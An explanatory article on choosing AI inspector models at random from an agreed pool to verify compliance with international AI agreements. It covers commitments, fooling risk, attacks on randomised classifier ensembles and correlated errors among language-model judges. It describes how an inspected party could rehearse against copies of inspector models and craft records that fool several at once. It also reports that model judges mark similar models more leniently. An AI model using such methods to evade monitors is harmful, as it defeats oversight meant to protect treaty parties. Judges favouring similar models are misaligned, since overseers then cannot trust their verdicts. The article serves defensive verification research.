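# Verifiable random rotation of AI inspector models

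## An inspector that can be studied in advance

Verifiable random rotation is a method for choosing which AI model checks whether a party has kept to an agreement. The parties agree on a list of models in advance. For each inspection, one model is chosen from the list using a random number that no party can predict or steer. Anyone can later redo the arithmetic to confirm that the right model did the checking. The method addresses the problem that a party with a copy of its AI inspector can practise against it in private as often as it likes, which is mostly not possible with human inspectors.

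An inspector model is an AI model, together with its instructions and settings, that examines the records or conduct of a party, such as a state or company, and reports whether that party broke the agreed rules. The report can be as short as one bit. An inspector model might read a million lines of source code and a year of logs, then send out only "compliant" or "violation". The operators can then wipe the machine's memory.

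### Why rivals might accept one

Rivals have long inspected each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount this history in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, and in their data on 33 arms-control treaties, bilateral agreements use mutual inspection 95% of the time.

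The evidence an AI inspector needs is often information a state wants to keep secret, whereas watching trucks reveals little about how a missile works. To find out whether a laboratory has trained a forbidden kind of model, an inspector may have to read the training code. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey of how states could check each other's AI work, Harack, Trager and colleagues think this code may be the most sensitive thing a state has to declare, because it contains so many of the state's discoveries.

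Governments have long feared that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would carry out industrial espionage, according to a historian of the agency cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The fear lasted even though the agency reported no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970, which suggests that good behaviour by inspectors will not be enough to reassure states about AI inspections either. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has its inspectors pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. This depends on inspectors following the rule, since they would still remember whatever else they learned.

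Human assessors remember what they see, and Harack and colleagues consider what it would take to keep them from passing on secrets. Those who had seen the most sensitive material might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years. In the extreme case, they might have to live and work for years at a site cut off from outside networks, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Unlike a person's memory, a computer's can be erased in front of witnesses.

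Choussat and Khoja (2026) do not accept that secrecy is the obstacle. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's laboratories with read access to nearly everything, and argue that this would leak little beyond what spies and employees who change jobs already leak. They may be right about commercial laboratories. An army or an intelligence service seems less likely to agree on those grounds, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that such bodies will be among the inspected.

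### How far the proposals go

Several groups have proposed AI inspectors, in varying detail. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose AI-assisted inspections that return only a verdict on compliance, though they call the idea speculative. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary on the paper, Hendrycks adds that states might be much more likely to agree to inspections that revealed only a one-bit signal.

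*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries would design together and then run on each other's AI models inside a data centre both trust. Because they had built it jointly, each side could believe that it was competent and had no hidden channel for leaking what it read. Scher and Thiergart guessed in late 2024 that AI work of this general kind was one to four years away. They warned that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy, and that models would have to become much harder to manipulate through what they read.

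Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare an AI auditor with the alternatives in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A fixed test program does only what its programmers foresaw. A human can follow a lead and invent a new test halfway through, but each intermediate result a human sees could leak. An AI agent can also follow leads, and its memory can be erased afterwards. In mid-2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues could not tell when agents would be capable and reliable enough. By August 2026, Choussat and Khoja, who do not want AI to replace human inspectors, assumed that AI agents could search a company's records for them, so the doubt about capability is now more out of date than the doubt about reliability against an opponent.

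The most detailed engineering is in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft for checking AI data centres between hostile states. A simple program can check whether a model is on an approved list by comparing codes. Deciding whether a model's outputs amount to forbidden use takes judgement, so the draft provides a sealed environment in which "inspector agents" can run. It picks the records to examine at random, but it does not specify which agents should examine them or by what criteria, and the problem starts with the choice of agent.

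### Known or hidden

If both sides know which model will do the inspection and each has a copy, as they would if they had built it together, the inspected party can test its records on the model in advance. Adjusting conduct or records so that a particular inspector model passes them, without complying with the rules, is called tuning. Suppose a doctored set of records has a one in ten chance of passing. A party that submits its first attempt fails nine times out of ten. With its own copy, it can prepare thirty versions, run the inspector on each, and submit one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the model's settings make its answers repeatable, that version will also pass the real inspection, and the other side never learns of the failed attempts.

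Real attempts would not be independent, but the party would also learn from each failure, and it controls every document the inspector will read. Harack and colleagues have the same worry about public tests, which let a party "teach to the test". The working draft on data centres points out that a careful cheat would rehearse on a replica and use only attacks that had worked reliably there.

Hiding the model stops the rehearsals, but the inspected party then has to let software it has never seen read its most sensitive files. Even a one-bit answer can reveal sensitive information, depending on the question. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test that checks whether a state's AI model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. From the one-bit verdict, a rival would learn of a possible gap in that state's defences.

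A hidden inspector is also unfair to an honest company, which cannot find out whether its ordinary way of keeping logs looks suspicious to the model. If the company fails, it cannot tell whether the model was neutral or whether its rival selected it for being harsh on logs of that kind. Changing the inspector often does not help if the rival decides when to change it and which model to use next, because the company can still suspect the rival's choices.

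Harack and colleagues describe the resulting negotiation over checking code as a kind of dance. The inspecting side cannot show that its code is reasonable without revealing it, but revealing it lets the other side write something that passes the check while defeating its purpose. Harack and colleagues do not know where the negotiation would end. Baker and colleagues suggest that perhaps some details should be open to scrutiny and others kept confidential, which is sensible but leaves open which details should be confidential.

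Harack and colleagues' appendices describe a method that points towards an answer. A party must commit to its material before it sees the code that will test it. If the material is dishonest, the party must then either risk exposure or refuse a test that everyone can see is reasonable. They note that each test works only once, because the party can prepare for it afterwards. Rotation also makes the party commit before it sees the test, but it relies on an unpredictable choice from a fixed set instead of an endless supply of new tests.

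### The scheme in one pass

For example, two rival parties, A and B, might agree to limit certain kinds of AI training, with eight inspector models to choose from and forty inspections a year. An inspection of A would run as follows.

1. A and B agree on the pool, the list of eight models from which every inspector will come.
2. They seal it by publishing a fingerprint of each model, so that nobody can later swap one for another.
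3. A fixes the conduct for inspection. It publishes a fingerprint of the records for the period in question, and from then on cannot alter them unnoticed.
4. The parties draw a random number.
5. A published rule turns the number into one of the eight models.
6. That model examines the records and reports whether it found a violation.
7. Anyone who wishes repeats the calculation and compares the fingerprints.

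If the draw is fair, each model does five inspections a year on average, and A has a one-in-eight chance of correctly guessing its next inspector.

The order of these steps matters more than any single step. If A could edit its records after the draw, it would have to fool only the selected model. If B could change the pool after the draw, it could put a model of its choice in the selected slot.

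The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common way of computing one, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Any change to the file changes the code, and no one can feasibly find another file with the same code. No one can work back from the code to the file except by guessing files and trying them. So if B has the hash of a model and A later produces the model, B can compute the hash again to check whether the model is the same one.

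A commitment uses a hash to fix a secret without showing it. Say A has thought of a number from 1 to 8 and wants to prove later that it did not change its mind. If A published the hash of the number alone, B could hash all eight possibilities and see which one matched. So A writes down its number, say 5, followed by a long string of random characters, and publishes the hash of the whole line. B cannot guess the string, so it learns nothing about the number. Later A shows the line and B hashes it. If the hashes match, A must have chosen 5 before publishing. Harack and colleagues describe a use in arms control, a cryptographic escrow in which a state commits to the details of its sensitive facilities and reveals them gradually as confidence grows.

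The seed is the random number that the published rule uses to choose the inspector. For example, if the eight models are numbered 0 to 7, the rule could be to divide the seed by eight and take the remainder. A seed of 83 leaves a remainder of 3, so model 3 inspects. The arithmetic is simple enough that anyone can check it without trusting B. Real seeds are far longer, but the rule works the same way.

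### Unpredictable, unsteerable, checkable

Random rotation helps only if the draw has three distinct properties. The inspected party must be unable to predict the result while it can still change its records. It must be impossible for anyone, including the organiser, to influence the result. Everyone must be able to check afterwards that the draw went as agreed.

Suppose B lists A's inspectors for the whole year on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope and leaves it with a neutral embassy. A cannot predict which model is coming, provided B's staff and the embassy keep quiet. When the embassy opens the envelope in December, A can also check that B did not change the list during the year. But B chose the list, so if B knows that model 6 is harsh on the way A keeps its logs, B may put model 6 on twenty-two of the forty lines. A would then learn from the envelope only that B had planned this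 in January.

Or suppose that an official of B tosses a coin three times behind a closed door to pick one of eight models, then announces the result. A cannot predict that result either, and if the official is honest, nobody has steered it. But A cannot check the toss, so it cannot tell an honest official from one who kept tossing until a convenient model came up, or who never tossed at all.

A printed rota has the opposite weakness. Once both parties have signed it, nobody can influence which model is chosen, and the rota is easy to check. But party A knows in March which model will inspect it in October, so it has seven months to practise against that model.

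Tossing the coin in front of both delegations meets all three aims for those present, but not for an absent third state, and the delegations must convene forty times a year. They can avoid both problems by drawing the number remotely, either jointly by exchanging commitments or from a public source of random numbers. Even a perfect draw does not improve the pool, so if all eight models miss the same violation, the selected model will miss it too.

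## How much an unpredictable choice of inspector can gain

The gain from rotation depends on how much the models' blind spots differ. The parties can measure this before they build a system to seal the pool of models or draw from it. They need the models, a set of test violations, and people who will try hard to get those violations past the models.

### The inspected party's best move

The estimate should assume that the inspected party has a copy of every model in the pool and knows the odds of the draw, but must choose its conduct before the draw. Computer scientists call such an opponent an oblivious adversary, which *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) defines as one with complete knowledge of the algorithm and no control over the randomness.

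Suppose the party wants to hide a forbidden training run and has thought of three ways to doctor its logs. In rehearsal, the first way fools models 1, 2 and 5 of a pool of eight, the second fools models 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the third fools only model 8. If every model is equally likely to inspect, the three ways pass with probabilities of 3/8, 5/8 and 1/8, so the party chooses the second and passes 62.5% of the time. Together the three ways fool all eight models, but the party can submit only one set of logs, so its best chance of passing depends on the largest group of models that any one way can fool. If some models are more likely to inspect than others, the party adds up the probabilities of the models each way fools and chooses the way with the highest total.

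*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) analyzes this game mathematically for image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and the defender picks one of several classifiers at random for each picture. In inspection, the violation corresponds to the picture, the way of presenting it corresponds to the alteration, and a pass corresponds to the wrong label. The results also apply to inspection because the proofs assume nothing about how the classifiers work and very little about which alterations the attacker can make.

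A model's fooling risk is the share of violations for which the party can find some conduct that the model passes. A rotating pool's fooling risk is the chance that the party's best conduct passes, averaged over all violations.

### Two models

Take two models with fooling risks of 0.30 and 0.26, and try to get 100 test violations past them. Each violation falls into one of five groups, and the numbers might come out like this:

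| What the party can do | Violations | Passes if model 1 always inspects | Passes if model 2 always inspects | Passes on average with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but not both with the same conduct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Fool both with the same conduct | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fool only model 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Fool only model 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fool neither | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
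| Total | 100 | 30 | 26 | 18 |

With the coin toss, 18 violations get through, compared with 26 for the better model alone. Nearly all the gain comes from the first row, where the party can beat either model but has to guess which one it will face.

In general, let r₁ and r₂ be the two risks and s the share of cases in the first row. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that a coin toss has a risk of ½(r₁ + r₂ − s), which here is ½(0.30 + 0.26 − 0.20) = 0.18. This is lower than the smaller of the two risks only if s exceeds the difference between r₁ and r₂. Here s is 0.20 and the difference is 0.04, so rotation helps.

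Rotating between two models can be riskier than using the better one alone. If one model has a risk of 0.05 and the other 0.30, s can be at most 0.05, because the first model can be beaten in no more cases than that. Even with s at 0.05, choosing between them by coin toss gives a risk of ½(0.35 − 0.05) = 0.15, three times that of the first model alone, so the parties should leave the second model out.

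With two models, the risk changes linearly with the odds of choosing each one, with a single bend at even odds. The best choice is therefore always either even odds or the same model every time. With three models, the candidates for the best choice are one model alone, two at even odds, all three at even odds, or one with probability one half and the others with one quarter each.

### Larger pools

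For larger pools, the models' separate risks give only a range for the pool's risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag sort the separate risks from smallest to largest and divide the first by 1, the second by 2, and so on. Whatever the odds of choosing each model, the pool's risk is at least the smallest of these results and at most the largest separate risk.

Suppose each of eight models has a fooling risk of 0.40. If the inspector is chosen unpredictably from the eight, the risk is at least 0.40/8 = 0.05 and at most 0.40, and both extremes are possible. The risk is 0.05 if the party can get the same 40% of violations past any of the models but must act differently to fool each one, because it then has only a one-in-eight chance of preparing for the right model. The risk stays at 0.40 if one way of doctoring the records for those violations fools all eight. So even if each model is tested carefully on its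 own, the pool might be eight times better than one of its members or no better at all.

By the same arithmetic, a ninth model can lower this pool's floor only if its own risk is below 0.45, because 0.45 divided by nine is 0.05, the current floor. A much weaker model makes the choice of inspector less predictable, but one time in nine the party faces an inspector it can easily beat.

To find the actual value within the range, the parties have to test the models together. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for a pool of any size. For each violation, the "matching penny gap" is the share of models that the party could fool one at a time, minus the largest share it could fool at once with one piece of conduct. The pool's risk is the average risk of its members minus the average gap across violations.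 If the party could fool six of eight models one at a time but at most three at once, the gap for that violation is 3/8.

The pool's risk also equals the average, over all violations, of the largest share of the pool that a single presentation of the violation can fool. If every model is equally likely to be chosen, testers can estimate this by finding the presentation of each test violation that fools the most models and counting how many it fools. If the counts for five violations are 0, 0, 2, 5 and 8 out of eight models, the estimated risk is 15/40, or 37.5%. A real pool would need far more than five test violations.

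Pools that look varied can have a gap of zero. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the example of classifiers with parallel boundaries, where any two that are weak at the same point have the same weakness there. An equivalent pool of inspectors would be eight copies of one model that differ only in their threshold for reporting a violation. Any conduct that gets past the strictest copy gets past them all, so the parties might as well use that copy every time.

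The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the testers search. If they miss the conduct that fools seven models and find only conduct that fools three, they will report a risk that is far too low. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) proves that finding the best attack on a large set of classifiers is in general NP-hard, even for the simplest kind of classifier, which means that no one knows a fast method that always works. The inspected party faces the same difficulty, but it may have years to search, while the testers may have weeks.

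### Running the whole pool instead

If the parties have agreed on eight models, they could run all eight at every inspection instead of rotating among them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts, this is at least as good as rotation if the parties choose the right rule for combining the verdicts.

Rotating among eight models performs exactly as well as the average of eight fixed rules, so the best of those rules must do at least as well as rotation. Each rule counts a record as a violation if at least a certain number of models report one, with that number running from one to eight. Suppose the party's conduct fools five of the eight models, so three report a violation. Rotation misses the violation with a chance of 5/8. The rules that require one, two or three reports catch it and the other five miss it, so a rule picked at random also misses it with a chance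 of 5/8. Similarly, if one model wrongly reports a violation in honest records, rotation and a rule picked at random each raise a false alarm with a chance of 1/8.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a majority vote over several copies of a randomised classifier, each with its random choices fixed in advance, can come close to the original's performance.

Rotation takes less computation than a fixed panel, since it runs one model instead of eight. That saving is decisive for the small devices that Dbouk and Shanbhag have in mind, but it matters much less for a treaty between states, where running eight AI models would cost little compared with the inspectors' travel. A fixed panel also lets the inspected party run all eight models at home and know whether it will pass. If one model's report is enough to raise an alarm, this knowledge helps the party only if it can fool all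 eight, but false alarms may make the parties unwilling to adopt so strict a rule.

As a middle option, they can draw several models each time. If the party's conduct fools six of eight models and a report from any drawn model counts, it has a 75% chance of passing when one model is drawn at random, about 54% with two, and about 36% with three.

The proof that a fixed rule is always as good as a random one holds only for two possible verdicts. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) studied cases with more verdicts in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. The benefit of randomising can be seen with five kinds of activity arranged in a ring, where a party can make the records of each look identical to those of either neighbour. A fixed inspector has to give the same answer whenever it sees the same ambiguous records, so it can be reliably right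 about at most two of the five, and its risk is at least 3/5. An inspector that answers at random can be right half the time about each, which lowers the risk to 1/2. In the most favourable arrangements they found, randomising cuts the best achievable risk by nearly 0.5. This might help an inspector that has to name the kind of violation, but it cannot help one that sends out a single bit, as the proposals for secretive states require.

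### Ten inspections in a row

Most agreements would involve many inspections, and a party with an ongoing violation has to pass all of them. Suppose its conduct stays the same, and the parties independently draw one of eight models at random for each inspection. If that conduct fools six of the models, its chance of passing ten inspections is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%.

| Models that the conduct fools | Passes 1 inspection | Passes 10 | Passes 40 |
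|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 5.6% | 0.001% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overlap matters so much because of the last row, where the conduct fools every model in the pool and a thousand inspections are no more likely to detect it than one. If even one model can detect the conduct, repeated inspections reduce the party's chance of escaping detection, though this may take a while. When the conduct fools seven of the eight models, the party still has about a one-in-four chance of being undetected after ten inspections.

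The calculation assumes that the first failure counts. If a party can fail, correct its paperwork and apply again with a newly drawn inspector, the random draws favour that party. Conduct that fools only two of eight models has a 25% chance of passing a single draw, but a 94% chance of passing at least once in ten draws. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found this effect in defences for machine-learning systems and recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible. A narrower rule should be enough for inspections. Each set of records gets one draw, and any second look at the same records uses the same model or a larger group that includes it. For new records, redrawing more often is not always better.

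### When cheating stops being worth it

Suppose a party deciding whether to cheat gains G if the violation passes and loses L if the inspector reports it, and its best attempt passes with probability p. Cheating benefits the party on average if p × G is larger than (1 − p) × L, so to deter it, the loss must exceed the gain multiplied by p/(1 − p).

To deter conduct that fools half the pool, the penalty must be larger than the gain. It must be more than three times the gain if the conduct fools six of the eight models, and more than seven times if it fools seven. If the conduct fools all eight, there is no chance of being caught, so no penalty is large enough.

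This changes the result for the two models with risks of 0.30 and 0.26. If model 2 always inspects, a party can be certain that 26 violations in 100 will pass, and no penalty will deter it from trying them. If a coin toss picks the model, the party can be certain of only four, and each of the other 28 it might try has an even chance of being caught. If it would lose more by being caught than it would gain by passing, a party that weighs the odds will try only the four. Running both models and acting on either report would also leave four. So where penalties are large enough, rotation protects as well as running the whole pool, while running only one model per inspection.

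Repeating inspections may add no deterrence. If a violation brings in the same gain every month and six of the eight models fail to detect it, the party passes three inspections on average before the first failure. It expects three months of gains and then one loss, so the loss must be more than three times the monthly gain to deter it, the same as for a single inspection. Repetition helps when the gain comes only at the end. A party that must train a forbidden model for ten months before gaining anything has a 5.6% chance of finishing, so a loss of about 6% of the eventual gain is enough to deter it.

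A cheat's expected loss depends on what happens after a report. Suppose a model wrongly reports honest records one time in fifty. Over forty inspections, an honest party then has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Its rivals will learn to treat a single report only as a reason to look more closely, which will reduce the cheat's expected loss.

### Choosing the odds

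The simplest way to rotate is to give each model the same chance, but this is not always best. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) picks a neural network at random to classify each picture and computes the odds from a Stackelberg game. In this game, the defender first sets the odds, and the attacker watches the system long enough to learn them and then chooses the attack that works best. The defender also wants to label honest users' pictures correctly, so the odds depend on how likely an attack is.

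In the first experiment, Sengupta and colleagues trained three networks of different types to read handwritten digits and built one attack against each. Even the best network, used alone, mislabelled 88% of the pictures under the worst attack. Choosing a network at random with equal odds lowered this to 76%, and using the computed odds of roughly 27%, 6% and 67% lowered it to 70%. With the computed odds, all three attacks work about equally well, so knowing the odds does not help the attacker choose between them.

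Differential immunity measures how much a group of networks can gain from switching. It is the lowest value, over all attacks, of (highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1), where "highest" and "lowest" are the attack's highest and lowest fooling rates across the networks, in percent. It runs from nearly 0, when some attack works equally well on every network, to 1, when every attack leaves at least one network untouched. In the digits experiment, the attack on the first network fooled that network 88.37% of the time and the best-defended one 63.63% of the time, which gives 25.74/89.37, or 0.29. Six well-known networks for recognising photographs scored 0.34.

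This measure takes less work than the joint test described above, since it requires only a table of each attack against each model. But each attack in the table was built to beat only one model, and an opponent who knows the whole pool would build attacks to beat several at once. The parties could use the measure to reject a bad pool, but they should not rely on a good score to accept one.

Sengupta and colleagues also found a case where equal odds did worse than a single network. They retrained the three digit readers on attacked pictures, which made them much harder to fool, and added a stronger attack. That attack fooled the best network 20% of the time, the second 10% and the third 40%. A uniform draw is fooled about 23% of the time, because it uses the weakest network a third of the time. (The paper gives about this figure for MTDeep, but its own table shows that it belongs to the uniform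 draw.) By the figures in the same table, dropping the weakest network and choosing the first 60% of the time and the second 40% would cut the fooling rate to 16%. The evidence is thin, since they tried the stronger attack on only 20 pictures, but the result agrees with the theory that a uniform draw can be as bad as the worst member of the pool but no worse.

If the inspected party already knows the odds of facing each inspector, it gains nothing by choosing its own conduct at random, because some single course of conduct always does at least as well as any mixture. Random conduct is useful only when the inspecting side might adapt to it, a situation that *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) analyses.

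### What happened to randomised image classifiers

No one seems to have tested rotating AI inspectors against a determined cheat. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers were hopeful at first but later found that most of the apparent gains were not real.

Early work mostly assumed that the attacker lacked some information. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, drew a network at random from a large pool for each request and found that this made attacks much harder, but their attacker had a full copy of only one network in the pool. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, used hidden random bits like a secret key when training their classifiers. Their security proof depends on an assumption that they could support with experiments but not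 prove. Both results are more relevant to a pool that the parties keep secret than to one that everyone has.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Randomization matters* that randomising between classifiers could beat any fixed classifier, even against an attacker who knew everything except which classifier would be drawn. They trained a second network on the pictures that fooled the first, and chose between the two at random. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the pair's robust accuracy (the share of attacked pictures labelled correctly) was 55%, against 42% for the usual defence.

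Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) broke the defence in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. In their reproduction with ResNet-20 networks, the pair of networks appeared to reach 61.1%. Under a better attack it fell to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of the single network it was meant to improve on. The same thing happened with all five types of network they tried.

The standard attack had failed for a reason that matters when testing a pool of inspectors. It altered the picture in the direction that was best against the two networks on average. Suppose that moving a picture to the left would fool one network, and moving it up would fool the other. The average direction is a diagonal, which may fool neither, so the attack fails even though fooling one would have been easy. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack instead goes through the networks one at a time and keeps a change if it doesn't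 improve the pair's score. They also tried it on three networks that another group had trained to have different weaknesses. A random draw among the three scored 43% under the old attack and 15% under the new one, even though each network resisted the attacks built for the other two about 87% of the time.

The theory published in 2023 explains part of this failure. An attacker could always fool the second network in Pinot and colleagues' pair, so the two networks' risks were far apart and the condition for a gain was very hard to meet. Choosing between the networks at odds of about nine to one was also a warning sign, because with two models the only sensible options are to choose each with equal probability or to always use the same one.

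Dbouk and Shanbhag then used the theory to train better pools, adding networks one by one and testing each against attacks on the whole group. With four ResNet-18 networks, robust accuracy rose from 48.7% for a single network to 52.1% for a random draw. A rival method, which trains four such networks to run together on every picture, reached nearly the same accuracy but needed four times as much computation. Four networks trained separately from different random starting points reached 51.4%, so most of the gain needed no special training.

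This gain is small compared with what was possible in principle. A robust accuracy of 48.7% is a fooling risk of 0.513. If all four networks had that risk, the lowest possible risk for the pool would be a quarter of it, about 0.13. The pool's actual risk was 0.479. For nearly every picture that could be altered to fool one network, the same alteration could fool most of the others. Measurements are needed to show whether AI models that read code and logs share weaknesses to the same degree.

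Later work has not changed the picture much. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) describes a pool of networks trained on scrambled pictures. The pool resisted standard attacks, including two that broke the same kind of pool without the random choice. Pinot and colleagues' defence also survived standard attacks at first, so the result needs a test by someone trying to break that particular pool. Such tests are getting stronger. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Heredia, Négrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) presents a new attack designed for random mixtures of classifiers. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) is closer to inspection because its method is meant for uses such as fraud detection. The method trains many small classifiers on different parts of the data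 and draws a random few for each decision, which made evasion significantly harder in their experiments. But they used synthetic data, and their attacker could only submit cases and see the verdicts, whereas a party to an agreement with an open pool would have its own copies of the classifiers.

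## Whether different AI models miss the same things

Language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and the best models seem to share more of them than weaker models do. The published work gives a fair idea of what to expect, but nearly all the evidence comes from exam questions and from tasks in which a model judges a piece of text. A group that wants to rotate inspectors will therefore have to measure how often its own models make the same mistakes.

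A similar problem arose decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote, in the hope that they will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), their programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later work by the same team traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault. Programmers who learned from similar courses and books tend to misread a specification in similar ways.

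Language models learn from heavily overlapping text, so they could easily miss the same things. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Voting among programs from different models gave about 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent programs would have given, compared with under 30% when a single model wrote them all.

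### Allowing for accuracy

Two good models agree a lot simply because both are usually right. Suppose two inspectors each give the right verdict 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 82% of cases, because both are right in 81% and both are wrong in 1%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

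similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two inspectors agree in 91% of cases, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree only as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. When agreement rises from 82% to 91%, the share of cases that both inspectors get wrong rises from 1% to 5.5%.

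Their own measure, CAPA, refines the formula above for questions with several possible answers. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how much probability each model put on each answer. For inspectors that output only "compliant" or "violation", without probabilities, CAPA reduces to that formula.

Goel and colleagues used it on 130 models and two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, including in all 14 subjects of one question set. Question difficulty explained little of this. The trend is a problem for rotation because the parties will want capable inspectors, and the capable ones are the most alike.

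They also had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The markers gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. An inspector might be lenient in the same way towards logs that a similar model helped write, which would be worth testing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the accuracy problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But shared errors help a party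 trying to get something past a pool of models, whatever causes them.

Kim and colleagues also found that having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to two models' agreement on the Stanford data and about 7 on the Hugging Face data, where having the same base architecture added about 8. On the Stanford data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. Models sold by different companies may also be the same underneath. One pair, sold by Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

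### Measurements from 2026

Newer measurements mostly confirm the earlier findings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in cases where the right choice was known. On one set of 400 cases, the models were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

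Those numbers allow a rough estimate for rotation. If each model errs 8% of the time and the correlation is 0.56, then when one model gets a case wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of getting it wrong too (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). So if a party found a record that got past one of the three models and submitted it for inspection by one of the three chosen at random, it would pass about 73% of the time. Rotation would catch it about one time in four, well short of the two in three it would catch if no two models missed the same cases.

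Errors in the answer keys can exaggerate the overlap. If the key is wrong on a question, every model that answered correctly counts as making the same "mistake", and the effect is largest for accurate models, which make few real errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions that four models all got wrong with the same answer. Two were grading problems, and the other four were real errors. In one of the real errors, all four models gave an energy per mole, because that is the usual convention, when the answer should have been per gram. An inspection could have the same weakness if every model in the pool assumed that a log followed the usual format and so misread an unusual one.

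Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the overlap in judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Some of those errors may be reasonable readings, because the answer counted as correct was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagree about such sentences.

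For rotation, the 51 items matter more than the 2.2 votes, because whichever of the nine models was drawn would get those items wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. By the same formula, thirty such models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so changing the model helped, but adding more models soon stopped helping.

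*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the study most like an inspection. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, then asked models to find them. When Claude reviewed the pieces twice in separate sessions, 52% of the errors found in either session were found in both. When a model from another developer did one of the two reviews, the overlap was between 37% and 46%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

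### What happens when someone tunes against several models

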